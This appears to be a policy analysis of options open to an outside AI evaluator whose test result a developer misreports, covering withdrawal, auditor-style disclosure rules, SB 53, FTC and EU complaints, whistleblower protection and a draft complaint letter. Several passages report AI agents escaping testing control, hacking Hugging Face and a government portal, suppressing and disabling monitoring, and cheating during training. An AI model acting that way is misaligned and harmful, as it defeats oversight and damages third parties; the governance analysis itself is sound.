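American companies also have to tell investors themselves. They report important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide from the investor education office of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that under Item 4.02 a company must disclose that investors should not rely on its past accounts because of an error, or that its auditor no longer wants them to rely on an audit report. Under SEC staff guidance, a company that has already reported the error does not have to file again if its auditor then reaches the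 same conclusion.

Under Item 4.01, the company must disclose that it has dismissed its auditor, or that the auditor has resigned or declined reappointment. Since a change of auditor may be harmless, the company must also report certain warning signs from the previous two financial years. These include some kinds of disagreement with the auditor, and any occasion when the auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on management's statements or was unwilling to be associated with management's accounts.

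The company writes this notice, so it could play down the dispute. It must therefore ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's explanation. If the auditor declines to provide one, the company should disclose that too, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2008). Companies must report an auditor's departure even when the regulator caused it. After sanctioning the audit firm BF Borgers, the SEC (2024) reminded the firm's clients to report its departure within four business days, though they could state that the firm was barred from practising before the SEC instead of including a letter.

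Investors seem to pay attention to these notices. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, a study by the data vendor sec-api.io, examined more than 8,000 disclosures from 2004 to 2023 and found a fall in share prices that grew over time. Much of the fall was probably a reaction to the accounting errors themselves, so it does not show what an auditor's withdrawal costs a company.

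In the UK, the *Companies Act 2006* requires an auditor that leaves a listed company, a bank or an insurer to give the company a statement of its reasons, whatever they are. The statement must also include anything connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know. The duty is lighter for other companies, where an auditor that leaves at the end of its normal term need not send a statement.

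The company then has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, or to ask a court to block it. The court can block it if the auditor is using the statement to "secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". The auditor sends a copy to the audit authority when it sends the statement to the company. If the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, it has another seven days to send a copy to the registrar of companies. An auditor that fails to do this without a good defence commits an offence and can be fined.

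The *Companies Act 2006* also makes an auditor's resignation from a listed company, bank or insurer ineffective without the statement. An auditor that resigns with something to report can make the directors call a shareholders' meeting to hear it. If AI evaluators had similar duties and rights, the evaluator in the example would have to say that it was leaving over the wrong figure, and the developer would have to send that explanation to the people who received the system card.

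These rules apply only to auditors of a company's accounts, so they don't require AI evaluators to explain a resignation. If an AI developer listed its shares in London, its financial auditors would have to explain why they resigned, but METR would not. An evaluator's obligations on leaving come mainly from its contract. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and note that the public rarely sees their terms.

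One proposal is to create a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could require evaluators who withdraw from an engagement to give their reasons. Evaluators could also promise in their own published policies to announce every early withdrawal and give at least a general reason.

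### What a withdrawal costs the developer

Without disclosure rules, a developer can weigh the harm of correcting its card against the harm of an evaluator's withdrawal that people may never notice. Suppose a correction would do the developer 10 units of harm, in embarrassment and staff time. A withdrawal that people notice would do 40, because customers and journalists would start asking what else in the card was wrong.

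If people notice an announced withdrawal half the time, the developer's expected loss from refusing to correct its reporting is 20 (0.5 × 40), which is more than the 10 it would lose by correcting. If they notice a silent withdrawal only one time in ten, the expected loss from refusing is 4, so the developer loses less by refusing. The two losses are equal when the chance of being noticed is 25%, since 0.25 × 40 = 10. An evaluator therefore does not need wide press coverage to change the developer's decision, but it probably needs to say something in public.

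A replacement evaluator can remove the developer's incentive to correct its reporting. If the developer can point to a new outside test, it might lose only 15 when a withdrawal is noticed. Its expected loss from an announced withdrawal then falls to 7.5, and refusing the correction again becomes the better choice for the developer.

But the developer cannot be sure of finding a replacement. If the chance of finding one is *q*, the expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × (15*q* + 40(1 − *q*)), which is above 10 as long as *q* is below 80%. Other evaluators can therefore make a correction more likely by asking why the previous evaluator left and declining the work until the developer has fixed the card. Standard terms of engagement, which Brundage and colleagues recommend to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, would also help.

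Leaving would hurt the evaluator too. Suppose it values future access to the developer's models at 30 and the benefit of warning readers by leaving at 12. Once the developer has refused, leaving would make the evaluator worse off by 18. A developer that knows this can ignore the threat. If the developer is unsure and thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluator will leave, its expected loss from refusing is 8 (0.4 × 20), which is still less than it would lose by making a correction. With these numbers, the threat works only if the developer thinks the evaluator is more likely than not to leave.

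An evaluator can make its threat to withdraw more believable by publishing a rule in advance. It might promise to withdraw publicly if a system card still contains a material error about its work 30 days after the developer refuses to correct it. Breaking that promise would damage the evaluator's reputation, which gives it a reason to leave. A British auditor is in a stronger position because the law requires it to explain why it is leaving, so a company cannot offer it more work in return for a quiet exit.

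A threat to withdraw also tends to work best before the evaluator carries it out. Once newspapers have reported the departure, the developer has suffered most of the damage and has less to gain from fixing the card. The evaluator can still give it some reason to do so by offering to publish a note about any correction, and perhaps to work with the developer again.

The real costs could be very different from these, and developers also correct mistakes for reasons other than fear. Anthropic resolved many of METR's objections to its 2025 pilot report, and there is no sign that METR had to make any threats. The calculation is more useful when a developer knows its figure is wrong and is deciding whether it can get away with leaving it uncorrected.

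### Staying or leaving

If the evaluator in the example stays, the developer can keep telling customers that an independent organisation tests its models. Many readers will assume that an evaluator with a serious objection would have left, so its staying makes the 10% look more reliable than it is. The developer also learns that it can refuse a correction without consequences, and may be less careful with the next card. Developers can benefit from having an evaluator before it has found anything, as OpenAI did when it cited its embedded assessments in support of its White House commitments.

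The main argument for staying is that nobody else may be checking the developer's safety work. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the monitoring weaknesses that METR reported to Anthropic in March. If METR had left in May over the sentence about the staff survey, it might never have seen the better data that Anthropic gave it in the autumn, and the sentence might have stayed wrong anyway.

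The evaluators most willing to leave over a misleading figure are presumably among the most careful. If one leaves, its replacement may have lower standards or closer commercial ties to the developer, and the public will still see an outside name in the system card. The replacement will also see only what the developer agrees to show it, unlike a new financial auditor, which has legal rights to information.

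However, an evaluator could use this argument to justify staying no matter how badly the developer behaved, because it might always catch something worse later. The argument also holds only if the evaluator's work has some effect. If the evaluator cannot publish its findings and the developer ignores its private reports, the public loses very little when the evaluator leaves.

Whether the evaluator should withdraw depends largely on whether it can contradict the system card while it stays. If it can publish its figure of 12, readers can see both figures, and its continued involvement misleads them much less. It should then usually publish, withdraw its consent to be cited, and keep working. If its contract prevents it from disputing the card, staying is much harder to defend, and announcing its departure may be the clearest warning it can give.

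Even then, the evaluator may have good reason to wait. Suppose the same team is halfway through testing whether the developer's newest model sabotages its own monitoring. Finishing that test could matter more than leaving promptly over the result from one small network, especially if the developer is likely to act on what the team finds. But another important test will probably come up soon and give the evaluator a reason to delay again, so it should decide in advance when it will leave if nothing changes, and tell the developer the date.

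The evaluator could also keep testing privately but refuse to appear in any system card. This preserves some scrutiny without letting the developer cite the evaluator's name, and may suit an evaluator whose findings the developer takes seriously. But the public would learn nothing from the tests, and the developer would get expert help without having to answer for the 10%.

An evaluator that leaves should keep its scores for the 40 runs if the contract allows, because a replacement may ask why it left and the developer may still decide to correct the card.

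## Reporting to authorities

An evaluator can also take the dispute to a public authority, whether or not it has withdrawn. In the invented example, it would report that the developer's system card lists four successes in 40 runs, while the evaluator recorded 12. An authority may be able to demand the transcripts or ask a court to order a correction. An evaluator whose contract forbids it to publish may still be able to report confidentially.

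Before reporting, the evaluator needs to know four things: whether a misleading safety report breaks a law the authority enforces, whether the authority takes complaints from outsiders, whether it must act on them, and whether the law protects the evaluator if the developer retaliates. None of the main authorities is satisfactory on all four.

| Authority | Is a misleading safety report unlawful? | Can an evaluator complain? | Must the authority act? | Is the evaluator protected? |
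|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General (SB 53) | Yes, if it is materially misleading about catastrophic risk and was not a reasonable, honest mistake | Yes, by writing in | No | Probably not |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if it is likely to mislead customers about something that affects their choices | Yes | No | Not by the FTC Act |
| New York Attorney General (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Apparently, on terms close to California's | Yes, by writing in | No | Only some individual contractors |
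| European AI Office (EU AI Act) | If the false result is in documentation the law requires; otherwise unclear | Yes, as a whistleblower | No | Yes, though its reach outside Europe is uncertain |
| UK AI Security Institute | It has no such law to enforce | Yes, informally | No | Not by any law specific to the institute |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to making the error in the example unlawful. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

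Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer that understated how often its model gives bad medical advice would probably not break this rule.

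The test in the example measures hacking without human help, so it covers the relevant kind of behaviour. But breaking into a small test network is much less serious than causing $1 billion of damage. The state would have a much stronger case if the developer had used the 10% figure to argue that its model could not carry out a major attack.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption makes the correction request more important. Before 5 March, the developer might have believed that four was the evaluator's figure. Once it has the evaluator's score for every run, it would struggle to argue that repeating the figure in its next system card was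 reasonable. It is less clear whether leaving the old card online counts as making the statement again.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and is now at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller companies that train frontier models, but they face no SB 53 penalty for breaking it because the penalty clause covers only companies above the threshold.

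SB 53 gives the public a reporting channel, run by California's Office of Emergency Services, but only for critical safety incidents. Most of these involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A wrong number in a system card does not qualify. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, even when they describe a qualifying incident.

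The evaluator would therefore have to write to the Attorney General directly. When he served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October, his department invited anyone with information about similar cybersecurity incidents or risks to contact it (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 does not require him to investigate a complaint or tell the evaluator what he decided.

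SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that it has broken SB 53, and may not punish them for doing so.

An evaluator's lawyer could try to argue that the definition covers METR's staff, since it refers to "an employee" without saying whose, and they are employees who assess these risks. But other parts of the law suggest that it means the developer's own staff. For example, the developer must notify covered employees of their rights, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting process. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly included contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 does not, so an evaluator should not count on its protection.

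The developer's own engineer may be much safer than the outside evaluator. If the engineer who changed the eight scores works on risk assessment and has reasonable cause to believe that the card breaks SB 53, she can report it to the Attorney General. If the developer then fires her, she can ask a court to intervene while her case continues. The evaluator who spotted the same error would have to rely on other laws.

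### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and broader law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and likely to affect what they buy or do. The claim does not have to involve a catastrophic risk, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

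The FTC has used this power against a false accuracy figure for an AI product. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without good evidence.

A system card is a harder case, because few customers read one before choosing a model. The developer could argue that a line about 40 test runs did not lead anyone to buy its product. The evaluator would have a stronger complaint if the developer's sales staff had quoted the 10% figure to a bank worried about security.

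Anyone can send the FTC a complaint. The FTC chooses which cases to pursue, and the complainant does not become a party. The agency's general policy is to keep complainants' names confidential, but the FTC Act does not protect them from retaliation. A first deceptive claim usually results in an order to stop, and the developer can be fined if it later breaks that order.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes this as an industry-wide investigation following the Hugging Face attack and notes that such investigations can take years. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

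The public accounts do not show whether the FTC is looking at system cards. Still, FTC staff are more likely to be interested in an evaluator's complaint when they are already investigating the company.

### New York and the United Kingdom

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53, and its ban on false or misleading statements appears to follow the one in that law. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An evaluator can write to the Attorney General, who does not have to act.

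The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection of its own. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and individual contractors who are not employers. A freelance tester who worked directly for the developer might qualify, but an organisation such as METR would not, because it employs its own staff.

The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory power over developers, who let it test their models voluntarily. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model, hand over transcripts, correct a system card or pay a fine. It can test the models it has access to, publish research and advise ministers.

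If the institute already had access to the model in the example, it could repeat the network intrusion test. A result near 30% would support the evaluator's case, but the institute could not make the developer change the card. A complaint about claims that mislead British consumers would go to the Competition and Markets Authority, which can impose fines.

### The European Union

European law protects an evaluator better than American law does, but it is less clear that the error in the example would violate European law. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer of a general-purpose model to document its testing and results, and to give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Writing four instead of 12 in that documentation would arguably infringe the Act, but the same mistake in a public system card might not.

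Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that had published the wrong figure would have to give the AI Office the right one if formally asked, or risk a fine.

An evaluator has no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model. Article 89 gives that right to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the Commission supervises the general-purpose models themselves.

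A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An evaluator could give the panel its evidence but could not issue the alert. After an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, but it does not have to. One misreported test on a small network would probably not justify an alert.

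An evaluator's employee can instead report an infringement as a whistleblower. The AI Office opened a confidential online channel for this in November 2025, and the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to such reports. The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects the organisation they work for. Ending a contract for services early can count as retaliation.

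Under the directive, a whistleblower who follows its rules is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They can report to an authority without reporting to the company first. National authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, but the directive does not set these deadlines for the AI Office.

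A Californian evaluator that tests a Californian developer's model cannot be sure of this protection, because an American court might not apply it to their contract. Retaliation is also hard to prove when a developer does not invite the evaluator back.

### What a confidentiality clause cannot forbid

American trade-secret law has a useful exception for reports to government. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret if two conditions hold:

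- The individual makes the disclosure in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
- The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The violation only has to be suspected. The immunity also covers a trade secret in a court filing, if the filing is under seal.

Suppose a member of the evaluator's staff sends the Attorney General the transcripts of the eight disputed runs, and the transcripts show a hacking technique that the developer considers a trade secret. If the developer sues her for disclosing it, the immunity should defeat that claim. She would lose the immunity if she sent the transcripts to a newspaper, and might lose it if she also used them to win a better contract.

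The developer could still sue over the confidentiality agreement, because the immunity applies to trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract. The employee or evaluator would then have to argue that the agreement cannot lawfully prevent people from reporting suspected violations. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, but they do not apply a single rule to every report. They may also consider whether the person took more documents than the report needed.

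The immunity protects "an individual", so it may not cover the evaluation organisation, and a member of staff is in a stronger position. The same section requires employers to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, a term that here includes individual contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade-secret case.

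Securities law gives stronger protection to people who report that a company misled investors. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding an individual who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If the developer had used the false 10% figure to raise money, the evaluator's staff could report that to the SEC. The rule would not cover a report to the Attorney General about SB 53.

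A confidentiality clause generally cannot override a subpoena. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluation agreements include a procedure for responding to one, in which the evaluator tells the developer about the demand where the law permits and asks for sensitive information to be kept confidential. An authority has to know that records exist before it can demand them. Even if an evaluator may only announce that "our agreement does not allow us to comment on our results", an authority can learn from the announcement whom to ask.

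Charnock and colleagues also recommend protecting individual evaluators from retaliation by their own employer. A manager at the evaluation organisation might fear losing access to the developer's next model and tell a tester to drop the matter. Without this protection, the manager could fire her for reporting it, even if she had a right to report.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

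The first well-known allegation of an SB 53 violation came from outsiders with no special access. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

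OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card.

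The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure about autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI also lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cyber capability. This partly helps OpenAI, because it chose the higher rating without being certain that the model deserved it.

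OpenAI's argument that its framework is ambiguous would help it more against a charge of misleading the public about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from the first charge, and OpenAI could say that it had read an unclear sentence reasonably and in good faith. The law has no such exemption for the second charge, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

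The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement over this release has become public. The office may have rejected the allegation, may still be looking into it or may never have taken it up, and someone who complains may not learn which.

The Midas Project relied on public documents, so it could argue freely. An evaluator with unpublished measurements of how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone could also have told the state whether OpenAI's substitute tests were any good, but its agreement with OpenAI might have restricted what it could disclose.

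Critics who have no contract with a developer can still face legal costs. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode, an advocacy group that had helped to draft SB 53, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. According to the two groups' accounts in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI demanded their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. An evaluator that complains should assume that the developer's lawyers may read its emails about the complaint.

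### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He made two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community.

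California's unfair competition claim against OpenAI covers allegedly misleading statements about safety. In the filing, Attorney General Rob Bonta objects to OpenAI's "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight during testing while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The press accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53 or a dispute over an outside evaluator's results.

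OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He complained that it had answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing CyberScoop.

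OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. He denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. He said OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. Myrow reported that the state disagrees and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June. No court has ruled on these claims.

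The suit shows that a state may treat a developer's assurances about safety as ordinary consumer deception, without a law about AI. It is weaker evidence that a state would act on a complaint like the one in the example. Bonta sued after hundreds of agents had attacked another company, whereas the evaluator would be asking him to act over a single misreported number before anyone had been harmed.

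Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53, but the total depends on how the court counts violations, and 400 violations would bring it to $1 million per defendant.

The case may also reveal information that evaluators could not publish. Each side can demand documents from the other before a trial, and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". But the public may see little of this information if the case settles early.

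Both sides in California's lawsuit against OpenAI have used published safety reports. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI cited an independent report on the attack as proof of its openness. Evaluators should expect a developer's lawyers to quote the parts of an evaluation that favour the developer. A developer whose admissions are quoted against it may write less next time, although writing something false would carry a larger legal risk.

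A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). An evaluator bringing its own case under the Unfair Competition Law would normally have to show that it lost money or property because of the misconduct.

Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, Republican attorneys general also demanded that no "OpenAI personnel" face retaliation for protected whistleblowing. An evaluator's staff might not count as personnel, even if they worked in OpenAI's offices.

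### When auditors must report to the regulator

A financial auditor of an American public company sometimes has to bring in the regulator. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies when an auditor learns during an audit that the company may have broken the law. Suppose it finds signs that managers paid bribes to win a large contract. The steps are:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines.
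2. It tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. It reports formally to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor modify its report or resign.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
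5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It must do so even if it resigns.

Investors and the company cannot sue the auditor over what it writes in that report, and an auditor that wilfully fails to report can face a penalty.

AI evaluators have no such duty or immunity. If a similar law covered the 12-in-40 dispute, the evaluator would report the false figure to the developer's board, and the developer would have one business day to tell the Attorney General. If the developer missed that deadline, the evaluator would have to send the report itself. The developer could hardly call a report the law required disloyal, and could not keep the evaluator quiet by offering access to the next model.

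But Section 10A covers only illegal acts, so an evaluator under a similar rule would first have to judge whether the card broke the law. It would not have to report a misleading chart that broke no law, or an error that the developer corrected in time. Auditors also seldom reach the last steps. The US Government Accountability Office counted only about 30 Section 10A reports to the SEC between 1996 and 2003. The low number may mean that companies fixed most problems before the deadline, or that auditors were reluctant to conclude that a client had broken the law.

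### The effect on voluntary access

The main objection to letting evaluators report to the government is that developers would give fewer of them inside access. An evaluator inside the company may see unfinished work, careless messages and mistakes the company is already fixing. A general counsel who thinks any of this could reach the Attorney General may prefer evaluators who only test the released model. The public could then learn less about the risks than it does now.

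Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They propose that the developer and evaluator agree in advance on the threshold for going to government, which body would receive the report, and what information the evaluator would still redact. They suggest keeping this route for particularly serious cases, such as potential legal violations or imminent threats to safety. The developer would then know that an evaluator could not report it to government over minor problems.

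An agreed reporting procedure would probably reassure some developers. They already run the risk that an employee, a rival or a group like the Midas Project will complain, and the law limits how far a contract can prevent such complaints. The procedure would at least give them warning and a chance to fix the error. It would not reassure a developer that is hiding a serious violation, but an evaluator that had to keep quiet could do little good in that case.

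Recent events offer only weak evidence of how reporting a developer would affect evaluators' access. OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators in the same week that California sued it. ITPro described the company as under pressure after the summer's incidents, so legal scrutiny may even have encouraged it to give access. However, no evaluator is known to have prompted the suit. If one did prompt a suit, OpenAI might no longer be willing to host evaluators.

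The clause could read:

> If the developer refuses to correct a material error about the evaluator's work, and the evaluator reasonably suspects that the error breaks the law, the evaluator may report it in confidence to the California Attorney General. The evaluator will give the developer's board five working days' notice, unless it reasonably believes that notice would lead to loss of evidence or that people are in immediate danger. The report may include any confidential information needed to show the error, except customer data and model weights. This agreement does not limit anyone's legal right to report a suspected violation to an authority at any time.

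The clause addresses the gap in the trade-secret immunity because the developer agrees in the contract that the evaluator may make the report. It covers both the organisation and its staff. The clause's last sentence prevents the notice period from delaying a report that a person already has a right to make.

### Reporting the 12 in 40

In the invented example, California's Attorney General is the best first choice because SB 53 directly bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The evaluator could also report to the FTC if the developer had used the 10% figure in its marketing. A report to the European AI Office makes sense if the developer sells the model in Europe and the evaluator has reason to think the required documentation contains the same wrong figure.

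If the evaluator has already published its correction, it can simply send the Attorney General a copy with the developer's refusal, leaving out anything it may not disclose. Under a stricter contract, it should see a lawyer first. The trade-secret immunity also covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation. Since the immunity protects individuals, the lawyer may advise that a named member of staff make the report. The letter might read:

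> We tested this developer's model and believe that its system card misstates our result. The card gives 4 successes in 40 runs of a network intrusion test, but we recorded 12. On 5 March, we sent the developer our score for every run and asked for a correction. It refused, and the lower figure was still in the card on 22 March. The developer uses that figure in the card to argue that the model is unlikely to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. We therefore suspect a breach of section 22757.12(e) of the Business and Professions Code. We do not know why the developer changed eight scores, and it may have had an honest reason. Please treat this letter as confidential. The transcripts contain information that the developer considers confidential, so please tell us how to send them securely if you need them.

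The sentence about serious cyberattacks has to be true. If the card says only that the model rarely breaks into the test network, the evaluator should quote that and let the Attorney General decide whether it is a statement about catastrophic risk. The letter should also mention any reasons the evaluator has to doubt the eight runs, such as a password left in the test files, because an investigator who discovers one later will trust the rest of the complaint less.

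The Attorney General could subpoena the developer's scoring records, which would show who changed the eight scores and why. He might then accept a corrected card and close the matter. More likely, an office with dozens of OpenAI incidents to examine would set aside a single wrong figure. The letter could still become useful later, such as if a second evaluator complained that the developer had changed its scores too. If the developer corrects the card, the evaluator should tell the office promptly.

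## How the lack of a legal right of access limits each option

In the invented example, the evaluator could write a strong letter to the Attorney General because it had its own score for each of the 40 runs. It had those scores only because the developer had let it test the model and keep the results. If the developer had kept all the records to itself, the evaluator would have had little more than its staff's memory that the number was 12.

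A statutory right of access to information or systems would end evaluators' dependence on the developer's consent. Company auditors and nuclear inspectors have such a right, but outside AI evaluators mostly do not.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that this leaves evaluators in a weak position runs as follows:

1. The developer decides who gets access.
2. It can narrow, delay or end that access.
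3. The evaluator needs access to prove that a safety report is wrong, and to do its next job.
4. Every step it takes against the developer therefore puts its evidence or its future work at risk.

The developer controls access to unreleased models and to everything inside the company, but not to models that anyone can download, so LMArena could test Llama 4 again without asking Meta. Developers also need credible evaluators, since customers will trust a system card more if METR has contributed to it. This gives the best-known evaluators some influence, although a developer rarely needs any particular one.

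A developer can easily narrow an evaluator's access, even before the work starts. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope of the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, it excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." OpenAI later reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for the incident. The outside investigators had no mandate to check this finding, which may be the most important one about the incident.

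Evaluators may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note in their earlier paper on model access that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The chief executives' pledges of September 2026 make it more embarrassing for a developer to shut evaluators out. But an evaluator cannot enforce a pledge, and OpenAI's first agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic's pledge is more useful to METR because Anthropic and METR then agreed on detailed terms.

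Evaluators need access to prove some errors but not others. METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its staff survey only because Anthropic had told METR about the missing answer. In the 12-in-40 dispute, the evaluator already has its proof and needs the developer only for future work.

Evaluators could also act together. In the earlier calculation, correcting the card was the developer's better choice if its chance of finding a replacement evaluator was below 80%. Suppose five other evaluators could do the work, and each independently has a 50% chance of declining. The developer then has a 97% chance of finding a replacement (1 − 0.5⁵). If a shared professional rule raises each evaluator's chance of declining to 80%, the developer's chance of finding a replacement falls to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and correcting the card becomes the better choice.

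Refusing to work with the developer can be effective even if some evaluators do not refuse. But an evaluator that accepts the work gets the contract the others turned down, and a joint boycott could raise antitrust problems. A published standard that each evaluator adopts separately is probably safer.

The argument's conclusion is therefore a little too strong. An evaluator with its own records and the right to publish can dispute a system card without losing its evidence, though it may lose the next job. An embedded evaluator whose notes have to stay in the developer's building can lose both the evidence and the next job.

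### What happens to each option without the records

Suppose the 40 runs took place on the developer's machines and the evaluator's staff could not take copies. The staff are confident that they counted 12 successes.

The evaluator sends a correction request but has no table of scores to attach. The developer replies that its records show four. The developer has not yet refused to correct an error in the sense used here, because the evaluator has given it no evidence of one. The evaluator can ask again to see the records, and the developer can say no. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any request for additional information unless they have a specific reason to deny it, and that they share that reason. If the contract included that term, the evaluator would at least learn why it could not see the records.

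A public qualification would also have to be weaker. The evaluator could not responsibly write that the true figure is 12, but it could write, "The card's figure does not match our recollection, and the developer has not let us check the records." Many readers would then assume that the evaluator had miscounted.

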